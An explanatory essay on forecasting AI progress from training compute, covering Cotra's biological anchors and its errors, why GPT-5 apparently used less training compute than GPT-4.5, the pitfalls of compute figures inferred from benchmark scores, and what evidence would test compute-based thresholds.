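In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to use compute to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes her method in detail.

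Cotra used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible, and estimated in several ways how much computation it took to produce a brain. She called these estimates biological anchors.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP, using 2020 algorithms | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network with the brain's processing power | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 | 65% in total |
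| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All animals' neural computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all the anchors being too low. The three neural-network versions differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. This might be about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but much longer for one that plans large projects. She considered values from one second to a billion seconds and called this the largest source of uncertainty.

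**Hardware price.** She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold.

She expected spending on the largest training run to grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

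Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by about 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.3, or roughly 2.5-fold, a year after 2025. Cotra compared what a developer could afford each year with the range of requirements and got an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median.

In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She had concluded that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that a model might not need training on very long tasks to do it. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

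Cotra had assumed that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so a model the size of the brain would need more data than she thought.

### Which inputs failed

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's later estimates. Her assumptions about spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate. Training runs also got longer, which she had not accounted for, so compute grew somewhat faster than she expected. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates 200%, or a tripling each year. Effective compute therefore grew an estimated 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

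Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. The study's rate was already low, at about 1.7-fold a year. Algorithmic progress appears to be faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

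GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the middle neural-network anchor requires about 10^11 times as much. By a rough calculation, effective compute would reach that level around 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and brings the date forward to 2032. At 10.7-fold growth, the date would be 2031.

Critics noticed several of these weaknesses early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended mostly on hardware prices continuing to fall, and pointed out that little evidence supported its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he thought the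 brain's computation was a poor guide to what AI would need. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant.

The brain comparison is still the most disputed part. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the Astral Codex Ten article, argues that estimating the required compute was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten responds to this kind of criticism by noting that the forecast hardly changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept. This shows only that the anchors' average is close to that anchor, and all of them could still be wrong.

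So far, the evidence counts mainly against the lifetime anchor, the lowest one. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 times the lifetime anchor, yet Grok 4 did not transform the world. The same total is about 1/800 of the lowest neural-network anchor.

Cotra's date also can't be checked yet. Critics call 2050 too late because most forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner, but those forecasters could be wrong too. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set rough limits on the date. Newer forecasts keep part of the method's structure. The AI Futures Project still estimates how much effective compute a given level of AI requires, but bases the estimate on the length of the programming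 tasks that models can complete rather than on the brain.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained each new numbered generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, until GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. But GPT-5 was clearly better. Ho and colleagues give it a capability of 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference about as large as a typical year of progress among leading models.

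Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

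OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 scores higher overall than that model on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, so a general measure of capability can hide the weakness that matters most to customers.

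Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably expected less from additional pre-training than from additional reinforcement learning. Some commentators went further and took GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* accepts that developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models, but maintains that larger pre-training runs still work. This is compatible with Redwood's conclusion, because a developer can rationally stop enlarging pre-training for a while, even if it still brings predictable gains, when another use of the same chips brings more.

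Epoch AI also notes that its finding covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

The savings from post-training may also have been temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for this kind of reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but no compute figure is public, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

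### Compute figures that come from test scores

Epoch AI inferred some of its published compute figures from models' test scores, so those figures can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores. On a chart of scores against compute, these models automatically land close to the curve that Epoch AI used for the estimates. Adding many of them would make the correlation look stronger without adding evidence.

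Whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its compute predicts depends on which compute estimate is used and which models it is compared with. Epoch AI's list of large models gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from benchmarks. Epoch AI's separate estimate of the number of chips and the length of the run implies 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, about two to nine times as much. With the lower figure, GPT-4.5 performed as predicted. With the higher ones, it did worse than Epoch AI's curve predicts but kept up with the trend for the Llama 3 models.

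This way of inferring compute also gives estimates that are too high when algorithms improve. Epoch AI did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because algorithmic progress would have inflated the estimate. The method would also have given a higher figure for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI concluded from other evidence that GPT-5 used less compute.

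Researchers can avoid the problem by removing the inferred figures, since Epoch AI's database records how it estimated each one. But this leaves mostly open models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The remaining sample therefore provides the least evidence about recent closed models, which matter most to regulators.

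### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be compute figures from developers, with separate totals for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generated data. Researchers could then compare them with a capability scale that does not use compute, such as the one by Ho and colleagues. The case for thresholds would be much stronger if compute predicted the capabilities of new closed models about as accurately as it did for the models in Epoch AI's tests. If models with the same total often differed in capability as much as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 do, that would greatly strengthen Hooker's argument instead.

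A developer could separate the effects of compute and algorithms by training four models, using old and new methods at both a small and a large scale. If the new methods saved two-thirds of the compute at both scales, multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency would be justified. If the saving changed with scale, a single rate of algorithmic progress would be misleading. The large runs would be expensive, but the developer could learn a lot from runs well below the size of its leading models.

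Tests would also have to control how much compute each model uses to answer. A score at one level of compute can't show whether a model is better because of its training or because it reasons for longer. Testing each model at several levels would show how far extra compute for answering can replace training compute.

Finally, benchmarks may not measure the abilities that people want to predict. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that led its capability index, met the standard it expects of employees. Even if compute predicted benchmark scores perfectly, researchers would still have to show that those scores predict how useful or dangerous a model is.
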